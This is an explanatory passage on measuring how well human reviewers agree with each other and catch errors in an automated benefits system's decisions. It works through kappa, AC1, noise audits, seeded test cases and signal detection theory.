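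The two tables could even describe the same files. Suppose the system granted half of the applications in each cell of Table A and refused the other half, and the office recounts the reviewers' answers as grants and refusals. Both reviewers would grant 460 applications (450 of the system's grants, which they upheld, and 10 of its refusals, which they overturned). Both would refuse another 460, and they would disagree on the remaining 80, with each reviewer granting 40. These are the numbers in Table B. Kappa would be 0.84 for agreement on who gets the benefit and 0.29 for agreement on which of the system's decisions are wrong. An office that wants to know whether its reviewers recognise the system's errors needs the second figure, so it has to record whether they upheld or overturned each decision.

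### The dispute over kappa

Critics of kappa object that a coefficient of 0.29 makes reviewers who agree on 92% of cases look unreliable. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) describe three evaluators who classified 57 clinical trials, partly by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on this for 84% of the trials, yet kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. (AC1 can exceed 84% because it is calculated from the share of pairs of evaluators who agree, which works out at about 89% here.) For a quality score that divided the trials more evenly, kappa and AC1 were almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.75. Zec and colleagues conclude that using AC1 might always be appropriate.

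Their data also support the opposite conclusion, that the low kappas were more informative than the high AC1 values for anyone who needed to find the unusual trials. One evaluator never chose "community", and the other two chose it 4 and 6 times. The published totals imply that these two chose it for the same trial only once. The evaluators therefore agreed on trials that randomised individuals, but hardly ever on which trials had randomised communities. AC1 for trial design was 0.78, even though, according to the paper, the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the usual one.

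The same disagreement arises when one reviewer gives every case the same answer. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was 0.000 for subsets of cases in which one annotator chose only the dominant category. The paper treats this as an artefact of the skewed answers and relies on the high raw agreement and AC1 instead. *ragR* (2026) points out that kappa is always 0 if one rater uses a single category and the other uses both. If both raters use only the same single category, kappa is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

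In the benefits office, a reviewer who upholds every decision without reading it would agree on 94% of cases with a colleague who overturns 6%. AC1 would also be about 0.94, but kappa would be 0. Kappa seems to describe this case better, because the first reviewer's answers contain no information about which decisions the second would overturn.

Vach and Gerke state the general objection to AC1 mathematically. If two reviewers have the same overturn rate and decide independently, AC1's chance term 2*π*(1 − *π*) is the probability that they will *disagree*. For a fixed level of raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one answer becomes more common, although high raw agreement is then easier to reach by chance. Two people who each overturned 6% of decisions at random would agree on about 89% of cases and have an AC1 of 0.87. The reviewers in Table A, who read the files, score only 0.04 more.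 In the paper's most extreme case, two raters each give a positive answer 90% of the time and agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement those rates allow. Their AC1 is 0.76, while their kappa is −0.11.

The coin-tossing model also gives an implausible result for Table B. It estimates that at least one reviewer tossed a coin in 4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 100%, of cases. The reviewers would then agree on half the cases, but they agreed on 92%. Reviewers can give each answer half the time simply because half the decisions were wrong.

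AC1 nevertheless became more popular. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), co-written by Gwet, compared the two coefficients using personality-disorder diagnoses of 67 patients. Vach and Gerke count 2 citations of this paper in 2013 and 107 in 2021. They complain that researchers now face criticism for using kappa, and call the pressure to switch an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

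Kappa's critics are right, though, that it depends on more than the reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each overturn 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones, and make their errors independently. If half of the system's decisions are wrong, their kappa is 0.72. If the same two people move to an office where only 3% are wrong, their kappa falls to 0.30, while their AC1 rises from 0.73 to 0.89. A difference between two offices in either coefficient may therefore reflect the systems they use or the applications they receive, rather than their reviewers.

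The fall in kappa reflects a real drop in how repeatable overturns are, even though the reviewers' skill has not changed. In the second office, almost two thirds of each reviewer's overturns are false alarms, and two people whose errors are independent rarely raise a false alarm on the same file.

Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, take neither side, arguing that the coefficients measure different things. They recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, reporting raw agreement and the frequency of each category, and adding at least one other coefficient as a check. This is good advice, especially choosing in advance, because an office could otherwise report Table A as either 0.29 or 0.91.

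Agreement on each category should appear beside the coefficients because it shows where reviewers disagree. Most people could act more easily on the statement that a colleague would confirm only one overturn in three than on a kappa of 0.29. Category agreement is not corrected for chance, but when both reviewers have the same overturn rate, the agreement on overturns expected by chance equals that rate. In Table A the rate is 6%, so the observed 33% is poor but well above chance.

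A review form with many tick boxes can make agreement look misleadingly high, just as a rare category can. Suppose the form lists 12 possible faults in a decision, and two reviewers each tick a different one. They agree that the other 10 faults are absent, so their agreement over all boxes is 83%, although they did not agree on a single fault. Adding four irrelevant faults to the form would raise it to 88%. Menzner and Leidner point out that empty boxes sometimes matter, for example on an aircraft-maintenance checklist. Whether an office should count them depends on whether its reviewers checked for each fault.

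### More than two reviewers, and answers that are not yes or no

Cohen's kappa is for two reviewers who both decide every case. The study with six rotating reviewers needs something else.

| Data | Usual coefficient |
|---|---|
| The same two reviewers on every case, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Several answers per case, the same number for each | Fleiss' kappa |
| Rotating reviewers, with some answers missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
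| Ordered grades, such as no, mild or severe harm | Weighted kappa or Gwet's AC2 |
| Numbers, such as weekly hours of care | Intraclass correlation |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between pairs of answers within each case. It calculates chance agreement from how often the reviewers as a group chose each category, rather than from each reviewer's individual rates. AC1 also has a version for several reviewers, so an office can report both.

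Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if answers were paired at random. In Table A these are 0.08 and about 0.113, so alpha is 0.29, the same as kappa to two decimals. Alpha is useful because researchers can calculate it when some answers are missing and can define how far apart two answers are. Chen and colleagues used it for their clinicians, who worked in changing groups of three.

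For ordered grades, a difference between "mild" and "severe" should count for more than a difference between "mild" and "moderate". Weighted kappa and AC2 do this by giving partial credit to grades that are close together. But the prevalence problem remains. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated summaries of court judgments. On one quality, they gave the same grade in 78.6% of cases and were never more than one point apart, yet weighted kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the grades were the same. On another measure, where the values were well spread, the two versions of weighted kappa were 0.91 and 0.85.

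The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in reviewers' scores that comes from real differences between the cases. Suppose applicants' needs for care have a variance of 30, and differences between reviewers' scores of the same applicant add another 10. The intraclass correlation is then 30 / 40, or 0.75. It would be lower for applicants with more similar needs, even if the reviewers were just as careful.

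The intraclass correlation comes in several forms, so a report has to name the one it used. *From Judgments to Issues* specifies two-way random effects, absolute agreement and single measures. "Two-way random effects" means that the calculation treats the cases and the reviewers as samples from larger groups. "Absolute agreement" means that the figure falls if one reviewer always writes down three hours more than her colleagues. A consistency version would ignore that difference. "Single measures" means that the result describes one reviewer's number rather than the average of several, which is what an office needs if one person settles each applicant's hours.

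### Confidence intervals and verbal labels

The reviewers decided only a sample of cases, and another sample would have given somewhat different figures. A 95% confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. For Table A, standard formulas give intervals of roughly 0.18 to 0.40 for kappa, 0.89 to 0.93 for AC1, and 24% to 45% for agreement on overturning.

These intervals are fairly wide for a study of 1,000 cases, because the figures for overturning depend mainly on the 100 cases that at least one reviewer overturned. In a study of 100 cases with the same proportions, only 10 would involve an overturn, and the interval for kappa would stretch from below 0 to about 0.65. In the trial-classification study by Zec and colleagues, kappa was 0.04 and its interval ran from −1 to 1, which covers every possible value. AC1's interval ran from 0.73 to 1. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in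 which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several forms of kappa. That is an advantage in small studies with skewed answers, but only if AC1 measures something the office wants to know.

An office can use the bootstrap to calculate an interval for almost any coefficient. A computer draws cases at random from the study, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has as many as the original sample. It keeps all the reviewers' answers to a case together, calculates the coefficient and repeats the procedure many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares labels from two AI models, used 2,000 resamples and drew them separately within each part of its sample. The benefits office should likewise resample its extra cases of separated couples apart from the rest. The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of cases,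 so six other reviewers might still produce a result outside it.

Software often labels the coefficient with a word, usually taken from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the full scale: values up to 0 are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, though they thought them a useful guide.

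Even a well-chosen scale would not suit every purpose. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth lines in children's teeth, notes that agreement that counts as good in psychology might be unacceptable in medical or forensic work. A label also hides the uncertainty in the estimate, since an interval from 0.18 to 0.40 overlaps both "slight" and "fair".

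The labels are particularly misleading for AC1, because Landis and Koch wrote them for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using them this way for that reason, as do Vach and Gerke. The agreement in Table A, for example, is "fair" by kappa but "almost perfect" by AC1. Applying the labels to AC1 is still a common mistake. Miao and colleagues call an AC1 of 0.52 between an AI reviewer and the majority of their human reviewers "moderate agreement". The two agreed on 28 of 40 analyses, and the published figures imply a kappa of about 0.20, on the border between "slight" and "fair".

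The benefits office would do better to set its own target based on the consequences of disagreement, because no general scale could determine how much is tolerable for a given benefit. At 92% raw agreement, 80 applicants in every 1,000 could get a different answer from the other reviewer. The office can discuss whether that is tolerable for a small supplement, and for someone's entire income.

### Two measurements from 2026

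Recent studies show that trained people can agree very little about the quality of an AI system's work. Miao and colleagues randomly selected 40 data analyses by AI agents, ten for each of four research questions, such as whether drinking coffee affects health. Three reviewers judged each analysis from a structured summary, without knowing that an AI agent had produced it. On average, reviewers passed 69% of the analyses, and a majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The average AC1 between pairs of reviewers was 0.30.

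The researchers preferred AC1 because kappa can be low when raw agreement is high, but raw agreement here was only about 60%, as calculated from the AC1 and the pass rate. Reviewers who each passed 69% of analyses at random would agree about 57% of the time. The corresponding kappa is about 0.06. The figures also imply that all three reviewers agreed on roughly 16 of the 40 analyses and split two to one on the other 24.

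With so few analyses, the true agreement could be noticeably higher or lower than measured. Still, the disagreement between reviewers weakens the finding that 78% passed by majority, since different reviewers could have changed the verdict on many of those analyses. The question was also broad, and reviewers who saw only a summary may have made different assumptions about what it left out.

In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds each rated the same 50 decisions by clinical AI systems. The decisions came from replays of real cardiology admissions, and each was the first point in its replay where automated checks had found an error. The annotators recorded whether they also saw an error, how much harm the decision could do, and whether it was clinically acceptable.

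| Question to the ten annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the decision contain an error? | 0.28 |
| Could it cause moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 |
| Is it unacceptable? | 0.04 |

Prevalence may have lowered these figures. If nearly every annotator had called nearly every decision acceptable, they could have agreed often and still produced a kappa of 0.04. This explanation is less convincing for the first question, because the physicians' reference standard in the main study confirmed 84 of 150 such errors, so the answers were probably not very lopsided. The pilot also contained only decisions that an automated check had already flagged, and clinicians might well agree more often on an ordinary mixture that included plainly sound ones.

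In the main study, agreement seemed to depend on the question as well as the reviewers. Three annotators from the same pool of ten rated each decision. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, but 0.28 for the clinical soundness of the decisions along the way and 0.23 for their potential harm. The researchers attribute the disagreement over harm to differences in how clinicians weigh omitted treatments, how much delay they allow and where they set the threshold for serious harm. They therefore describe a safety rate as a claim about a stated standard. A benefits office could similarly expect its reviewers to agree less on how much hardship a wrong refusal would cause than on whether a payslip shows an income above the limit.

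### When reviewers agree on a wrong answer

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, and Menzner and Leidner caution that agreement alone does not prove that a set of answers is valid.

Reviewers in one office can pick up the same error in many ways. Suppose the rules count child maintenance as income, but all six reviewers learned from the training slides that it doesn't count. They will agree on the wrong decision for every application where maintenance makes the difference. A page missing from the scanned file can also lead two reviewers who have never met to make the same mistake.

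A larger double-review study would measure agreement more precisely, but it would not reveal such errors. If 50 of the 900 decisions that both reviewers upheld in Table A were wrong, every coefficient calculated from the table would stay the same.

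## Finding why reviewers disagree and choosing the remedy

Two reviewers who disagree on 80 of 1,000 applications may need training, a clearer rule or fewer files a day. Different causes can produce the same agreement coefficient, so the office has to find the cause before choosing a remedy.

### Three kinds of noise

Kahneman and colleagues divide noise into components. Level noise means that some reviewers are stricter than others on average. Pattern noise means that reviewers respond differently to particular cases, for example because one gives more weight to debts and another to caring duties. Occasion noise means that the same reviewer's judgments vary from one occasion to the next. She might score an application lower at the end of a long day than she would have that morning.

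*Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* points out that noise need not be random, since it also arises when each person consistently applies a different standard.

Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's equation for the total, which it calls system noise:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Suppose two reviewers score applicants' hardship from 0 to 100, and the office pays a supplement to any applicant scored above 50. There are two applicants. One cares for her mother, and the other is in debt.

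| | Carer | Applicant in debt | Reviewer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1** | 74 | 38 | 56 |
| **Reviewer 2** | 46 | 42 | 44 |
| **Average** | 60 | 40 | 50 |

The reviewers' averages each lie 6 points from the overall average of 50, so level noise is 6. Reviewer 1 is 6 points more generous than average, so one would expect her to give the carer 66, but she gives 74, which is 8 points more. The other three scores also differ from the expected scores by 8 points, so pattern noise is 8. The carer's two scores each lie 14 points from their average, and the other applicant's each lie 2 points from theirs. The squares of these distances (196, 196, 4 and 4) average 100, so system noise is the square root of 100, or 10. The equation holds, since 10² = 6² + 8².

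The components add up as squares, so removing the smaller one reduces total noise by less than its own size. If training made both reviewers equally strict on average, total noise would fall only from 10 to 8. Reviewer 2 is stricter overall but more generous to the applicant in debt, so telling him to be more lenient with everybody would widen the reviewers' disagreement about that applicant.

With one score per reviewer and applicant, the office cannot tell whether Reviewer 1 always favours carers or happened to be in a generous mood. The 8 points of pattern noise therefore include occasion noise, which the office can separate out only if reviewers score some cases twice. Suppose the square root of the average squared difference between a reviewer's two scores is 5.7. Dividing by √2, because both scores vary, gives an occasion noise of about 4. The stable part of pattern noise is then √(64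 − 16), or about 6.9. Hai-Jew quotes the book's warning that people who recognise a case tend to repeat their earlier answer, which would make occasion noise look smaller than it is.

Occasion noise can be considerable even among specialists. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, cite one study in which pathologists' assessments of the same biopsies at different times correlated at only 0.61, and another in which experts' estimates of how long the same software task would take varied by 71%. Kahneman and colleagues nevertheless consider pattern noise the largest component of noise in many systems, according to Kling's review of their book for Econlib. If so, an office that only looks for its strictest reviewer will often miss most of the problem.

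### Running a noise audit

A noise audit measures how much people who do the same job vary in their answers to the same cases. Because every reviewer answers every case, it is easy to separate level noise from pattern noise.

The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises the procedure in the book's appendix. The organisation first puts together a team that includes experts on the decisions, a project manager and a senior sponsor accountable for the quality of the decisions. The experts then write cases that resemble the real work, because otherwise nobody will trust the results. They also write a questionnaire for reviewers to complete after the cases, about which facts mattered most to them and how they think their answers compare with the average.

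Before the audit, the team shows the cases to the managers and asks for objections. It also gets them to commit to accepting the results, and asks how far apart they expect two reviewers to be. The team introduces the exercise to the reviewers as a "decision making study" and promises not to share individual answers. The reviewers then answer all the cases at the same time, perhaps over half a day, without contacting one another. Finally, the team calculates the components, uses the questionnaires to look for reasons for the disagreement, and recommends changes to the managers.

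The team can still keep the promise of anonymity if it gives each reviewer a code. Without these codes, nobody could calculate each reviewer's average, and a reviewer could not find out privately that she is the strictest in the office.

The team also needs enough cases. If pattern noise is 8 points and each reviewer scores 10 cases, the reviewers' averages will scatter by about 8 / √10, or 2.5 points, even if they are all equally strict.

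The best-known noise audit took place at an insurance company. According to Kahneman's account in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), about 50 underwriters, who set the price of insurance, each named a premium for the same realistic cases. The auditors measured the difference between two underwriters' premiums as a percentage of their average. For example, premiums of 8,000 and 14,000 differ by 6,000, or about 55% of their average of 11,000.

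The company's executives expected differences of about 10%, according to Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. A separate survey of 828 executives from various industries gave the same median answer. The audit found a median difference of 55% among the company's underwriters, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives 43% for its claims adjusters.

This was only one company, and other cases might have produced a smaller or larger figure. The 55% also combines all the components of disagreement, so the company could not tell from it whether to retrain the underwriters who set the highest premiums or rewrite its pricing guidance. But the gap between 10% and 55% is too large to blame on the choice of cases alone, and nobody at the company had noticed it. In *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (Frueh, 2022), Kahneman suggests this is because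 underwriters never learn whether a premium was right, yet grow more confident with experience as they come to agree with their own earlier decisions. Benefits reviewers seldom hear what became of an applicant, and their confidence probably grows in the same way.

Grants and refusals need a slightly different calculation, with each grant recorded as 1 and each refusal as 0. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had people label everyday statements as plausible or implausible. They measured level noise as the standard deviation of the annotators' averages. In a benefits office, those averages would be the reviewers' grant rates.

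Pattern noise was harder for them to measure. They first defined it as the standard deviation of the cases' averages, but this is 0.49 even when everyone agrees that 60 of 100 statements are plausible and 40 are not. They therefore proposed measuring how much the spread of answers varies from case to case. This is 0 when everyone agrees, but by their formula it would also be 0 if the annotators split evenly on every statement. If all its reviewers answer every case, an office can avoid both problems by using the method from the hardship example, which is to calculate the variance of the 1s and 0s within each case, average it over the cases and subtract the square of the level noise.

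### Comparing reviewers who receive files at random

An office that assigns files to reviewers at random can look for level noise without an audit. Each reviewer gets roughly the same mix of applications, so a difference in their refusal rates that is too large to be chance must come from the reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each receive 400 random files, and the first refuses 22% while the second refuses 15%. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 12.4, so the first reviewer is probably stricter.

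The same 7-point gap would be much weaker evidence of a real difference if the office had picked the two reviewers with the highest and lowest refusal rates out of 20. Even if all 20 were equally strict and refused 15% of applications in the long run, the highest and lowest rates would typically be almost 7 points apart. Before it singles anyone out, the office should therefore test whether the rates of all its reviewers vary more than chance would explain.

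The differences between asylum judges in the United States are far too large for that explanation. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared how often judges in the same immigration court granted asylum to people of the same nationality. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of being granted asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another. These are extremes, and the strength of applicants' claims varies, but courts generally assigned cases without regard to their merits, so one judge is unlikely to have received nearly all the strong claims and the other nearly all the weak ones. The comparison does not show which judge applied the law more accurately.

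When files are not assigned at random, equally strict reviewers can have different refusal rates. Suppose two reviewers each refuse 10% of simple applications and 40% of complicated ones. The new reviewer receives 300 simple files and 100 complicated ones, and refuses 70 of the 400, or 17.5%. The experienced reviewer receives 100 simple files and 300 complicated ones, and refuses 130, or 32.5%. The office can correct for this if it has recorded which files were complicated. If a supervisor just passes on whatever looks suspicious to her, the office has no record it can use to make the correction. Even when files are assigned at random, letting reviewers hand back difficult ones can create the same problem, so the office should analyse files by the reviewer who first received them.

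Two reviewers can each refuse 20% of applications and still disagree, because they might refuse entirely different people. Comparing refusal rates can show that one reviewer is stricter overall, but it does not reveal most pattern noise.

### Finding the question that causes disagreement

When reviewers answer several questions before reaching a decision, the office can check each question separately. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, propose this for content moderation, where people check whether material complies with an online platform's policies. In their example, three reviewers answer nine questions about each of 1,528 products to decide whether the products are being marketed to suitable audiences.

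The auditors calculate Fleiss' kappa for each question and report four of the results: 0.65, 0.55, 0.09 and 0.40. The low value for the third question suggests that its wording or design may be at fault. They then use a chi-square test to check whether the answers to each question are related to the final classification. If reviewers disagree about a question that has no effect on the outcome, the office can leave it until later. If correct answers are available, the auditors can also test whether error rates differ between teams by more than chance.

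The method also applies to changes in the review process. Suppose one team stops seeing the previous reviewer's decision, and its disagreement rate rises from 8% to 12%. Over the same period, the rate rises from 10% to 11% in a team whose process stayed the same. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an estimated effect of 3 percentage points. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two teams' rates would have changed by the same amount if neither process had changed.

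Yang and colleagues demonstrated the calculations on synthetic data, so they did not test whether rewriting the third question would reduce errors in real moderation. Kappa can also be low because most answers fall into one category, so auditors would need to rule that out before blaming the wording.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

To reduce level noise, the office needs to give reviewers a shared idea of where the line is. In a calibration exercise, reviewers independently decide the same reference cases, then compare their decisions with answers and reasons the office settled in advance. The most useful cases lie close to the line, since reviewers will already agree on clear ones, such as refusing an applicant with ten times the permitted income. The office should test the effect a few weeks later with new cases, because reviewers may remember the old ones.

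The office can also correct scores arithmetically. In the hardship example, it could subtract 6 points from each of Reviewer 1's scores and add 6 to each of Reviewer 2's. The carer would then get 68 or 52 and qualify either way, but pattern noise of 8 points would remain.

To reduce pattern noise, reviewers need clearer criteria, such as how much weight to give debts compared with caring duties. In Frueh's interview, Kahneman mainly recommends breaking up the judgment, so that reviewers assess each aspect separately before making the overall decision. He takes this from hiring, where structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones, although neither predicts it well. He concedes that a fair amount of the book's advice on reducing noise is speculative and that nobody has tested it directly. An office that adopts this advice should repeat the audit afterwards.

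Averaging several independent scores reduces all the components of noise. If total noise is 10 points, the average of two reviewers has noise of 7.1 (10 / √2), and the average of four has noise of 5. The reviewers' shared bias stays the same. Asking one person twice avoids the need for a second reviewer but is much less effective. Hai-Jew quotes an estimate that a second guess of one's own gives roughly a tenth of the benefit of somebody else's opinion, and more after a delay.

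Discussion is a less dependable way to combine opinions. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts estimated the disease risks of releasing birds into the wild, discussed their answers and estimated again. Noise rose for nine of the 20 quantities, fell for seven and stayed the same for four. Wahid and colleagues warn that doctors who discuss a patient's treatment may spread one another's errors, and suggest that everyone write down a recommendation first.

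If repeated cases reveal much occasion noise, the office can limit the number of files per day, schedule breaks or keep difficult files for the morning. It should first check whether the time of day matters. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that researchers dispute the "hungry judge" effect, a well-known finding that judges become harsher as a break approaches. The office can test for such an effect more reliably if it gives out files in random order, because difficult files will not collect at the end of the day.

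None of these measures can settle a question that the rule leaves open, such as whether separated spouses who share a flat live alone. Someone with authority over the policy has to choose an answer and apply it to everybody. Sometimes it is better to change the application form. Kling criticises Kahneman and colleagues for neglecting the literature on manufacturing, which found that preventing defects early achieves more than adding inspectors later. If the form asked separated applicants whether they share meals and money, reviewers would have to guess less.

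### Asking reviewers to look again

Offices often ask reviewers to recheck their own work, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested five ways of doing so. They had 643 people without special expertise estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments, after practising on ten others with known prices. Two groups then reviewed their estimates one by one, and one of these groups also saw a statistical model's price estimates. The other three compared apartments in pairs.

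The researchers chose pairs at random for one of the paired groups. A program chose them for the other two, picking pairs that the participant had probably ranked differently from most people. For example, it showed apartments A and B side by side if the participant had priced A below B and most people would have done the opposite. One of these two groups also saw how most people would rank the pair. The program had learned how most people would rank pairs from 800 other participants' comparisons, so it did not need the true prices.

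| How participants reviewed | Estimates changed | Average gain in accuracy | Average gain in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by one | 29% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Random pairs | 29% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Selected pairs | 39% | $33,132 | $26,486 |
| Selected pairs, majority view shown | 43% | $28,054 | $26,314 |
| One by one, model's price shown | 67% | $104,863 | $122,188 |

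The gain in accuracy measures how much closer estimates moved to the listing price, and the gain in consistency measures how much closer they moved to the average estimate. People who simply looked again changed almost a third of their estimates without becoming noticeably more accurate or consistent. Looking at selected pairs helped, but also seeing the majority's ranking made no significant difference. Seeing the model's prices helped most, but an office can offer such advice only if it has reliable answers to build a model from.

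In a benefits office, a program could show a reviewer two files with a message that she granted one and refused the other, although her colleagues would usually have done the reverse. It is uncertain whether this would work, because the experiment involved laypeople judging prices, and trained reviewers may have less room to improve. The majority in the experiment was also usually right, since the program's rankings matched the real order of prices for 88.5% of pairs. In a pilot on predicting criminal behaviour, the researchers tried conventional machine advice, which was right only 58% of the time. It did not significantly improve consistency, and in a fair number of cases it led people away from correct answers.

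### Whether reviewers ought to be consistent

Pressure for consistency can lead reviewers to make the same errors. Suppose their estimates of an applicant's weekly hours of care have a bias of 3 hours and noise of 6 hours, so the average squared error is 9 + 36, or 45. A calibration exercise with badly chosen reference cases then reduces the noise to 2 hours but raises the bias to 7. The reviewers now agree much more closely, but their average squared error has risen to 49 + 4, or 53, so applicants get worse decisions.

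Reducing disagreement can also suppress reasonable minority views. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that moral judgments vary with background and experience, so methods that reduce disagreement may steer members of minorities towards the majority's opinion. A reviewer who grew up in an overcrowded flat may understand a shared household better than her five colleagues do. Kahneman accepts, in Frueh's interview, that uniform procedures can demoralise people and make the work more bureaucratic. US judges disliked the sentencing guidelines that limited their discretion. Kahneman told Nesterak that after the guidelines became advisory in 2005, noise returned to roughly its earlier level and the judges were happier.

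Disagreement between judges can be unfair to defendants. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average, and suggest that this could violate equal treatment under the law. Courts and insurers are supposed to speak with "one voice", according to The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*. A sentence should therefore depend on the crime and not on which judge hears the case, whatever the judges prefer.

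This reply seems right about individual decisions. If one reviewer in six holds a minority view on shared households, it helps only the applicants whose files happen to reach her, and not others with the same facts. If she is right, the office should change the rule for all of them. Kahneman similarly tells Frueh that diversity is valuable while people are working towards a decision, even if the final decisions should be uniform. He would also let a reviewer depart from the usual answer when a file contains a fact that is decisive by itself.

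But a uniform rule can be wrong too, and then nobody receives the right decision. With no disagreement among reviewers, the office also has less reason to look at the rule. A reviewer who thinks the rule on separated couples is mistaken should therefore apply it and record her objection in the file, and someone with the power to change the rule has to read those objections.

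## Measuring reviewer error with cases whose answer is known

Comparing reviewers cannot reveal an error that they all make. If everyone in the benefits office wrongly believes that child maintenance doesn't count as income, they will agree on every file where it matters. The office can find such errors by giving reviewers seeded cases, which look like ordinary files but have a known answer. It can then count misses and false alarms.

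### Building and placing the cases

The best test cases are based on errors the system has actually made, which the office can collect from appeals, complaints and earlier audits. A test team takes a closed file with a clear answer, changes the names and numbers, and introduces one error into the automated decision. For example, the system might treat an applicant's weekly payslips as monthly and grant a benefit to someone who earns more than four times the income it calculated.

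The seeded errors should vary in how much harm they would do and how hard they are to spot, and the team should record harm and difficulty separately. A trivial underpayment may take half an hour to find, while a misread date on the first page may cost someone their entire income. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors, the office will want to know whether the ones they missed were mostly trivial.

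Two people who know the rules should then work out each answer independently, from the written rules rather than reviewers' usual practice. If they disagree, the team should drop the case. For example, cases about separated couples who share a flat make poor seeded cases until somebody settles the rule.

About half of the seeded cases should contain correct automated decisions. If every seeded decision were wrong, a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score, and reviewers who learned to recognise the seeded cases, perhaps because the scans were unusually clean, would know to overturn them. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes a similar problem with a memory test. Someone who sees 25 faces and later answers "yes" when asked about each of them scores 100%, but may say "yes" to every face. Wixted finds it surprisingly common for researchers to make the mistake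 of relying on such a score. Some of the correct decisions should look odd, such as a grant to someone whose income is just under the limit.

The team mixes the cases into normal work at a low rate and at random times of day. Staff can know that the office tests them, but not when or with which files. Even a low rate of seeding changes the work somewhat. Suppose each reviewer decides 50 files a day, including one seeded error and one seeded right decision. If 3% of the real decisions are wrong, the seeded error raises the share of wrong decisions the reviewer sees to about 5%.

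A seeded decision must never take effect. Once the reviewer has submitted it, the case-management system has to stop the letter or payment and leave the case out of the office's statistics. It must not show the reviewer beforehand that it will do so. A careful reviewer may ring the applicant, so the telephone number in the file should reach the test team. If she reports the planted error as a system fault, someone should tell the engineers it was planted before they start looking for the cause.

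The office then calculates the share of seeded errors that each reviewer missed and, separately, the share of correct decisions that each one overturned. It should also read each reviewer's reasons. A reviewer who overturns the weekly-payslip decision because he misread the applicant's age has reached the right result without noticing the seeded error, and may make the same mistake in a real file.

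### Airports and laboratories

Real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that an airport can hardly judge its screeners by what they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts an X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. The software records screeners' responses and calculates the share of projected weapons that each person detects (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must take extra training and pass a test before they resume work. At the European airport in the study, screeners detected 88% of the projected weapons on average.

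A screener who stopped every bag would detect every projected weapon, so the airport also has to measure false alarms. It can count these from ordinary work, because practically every bag without a projected weapon is harmless. The benefits office cannot do the same, because its ordinary files contain an unknown number of wrong decisions, so it needs to seed cases whose decisions are known to be right.

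GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2016 that airports had not sent complete test results to the national database of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), partly because of incompatible software. The gaps limited the TSA's ability to use the data to improve training.

Clinical laboratories in the United States must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patient samples, or face sanctions, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Such samples can test the equipment and handling as well as the person who reads the result. A benefits office could similarly send a made-up application through the whole process, starting with the scanner, to find errors that arise before a reviewer opens the file.

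### Separating sensitivity from the threshold

Suppose the seeded cases give these results for two reviewers in the benefits office.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong decisions overturned** | 80% | 60% |
| **Right decisions overturned** | 10% | 3% |

B misses twice as many errors as A, but signal detection theory suggests that sending him on a course about spotting them would be a waste of time.

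Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before they act. A reviewer reads each file and forms an impression of how wrong the automated decision is. Wrong decisions look worse on average, but impressions vary, so some right decisions look worse than some wrong ones. The reviewer overturns a decision when the impression passes a threshold.

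In the simplest version, the impressions form two bell curves with the same spread, one for right decisions and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to the point where the reviewer starts to overturn. A positive *c* means that the reviewer wants relatively strong evidence. Wixted gives the formulas:

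*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

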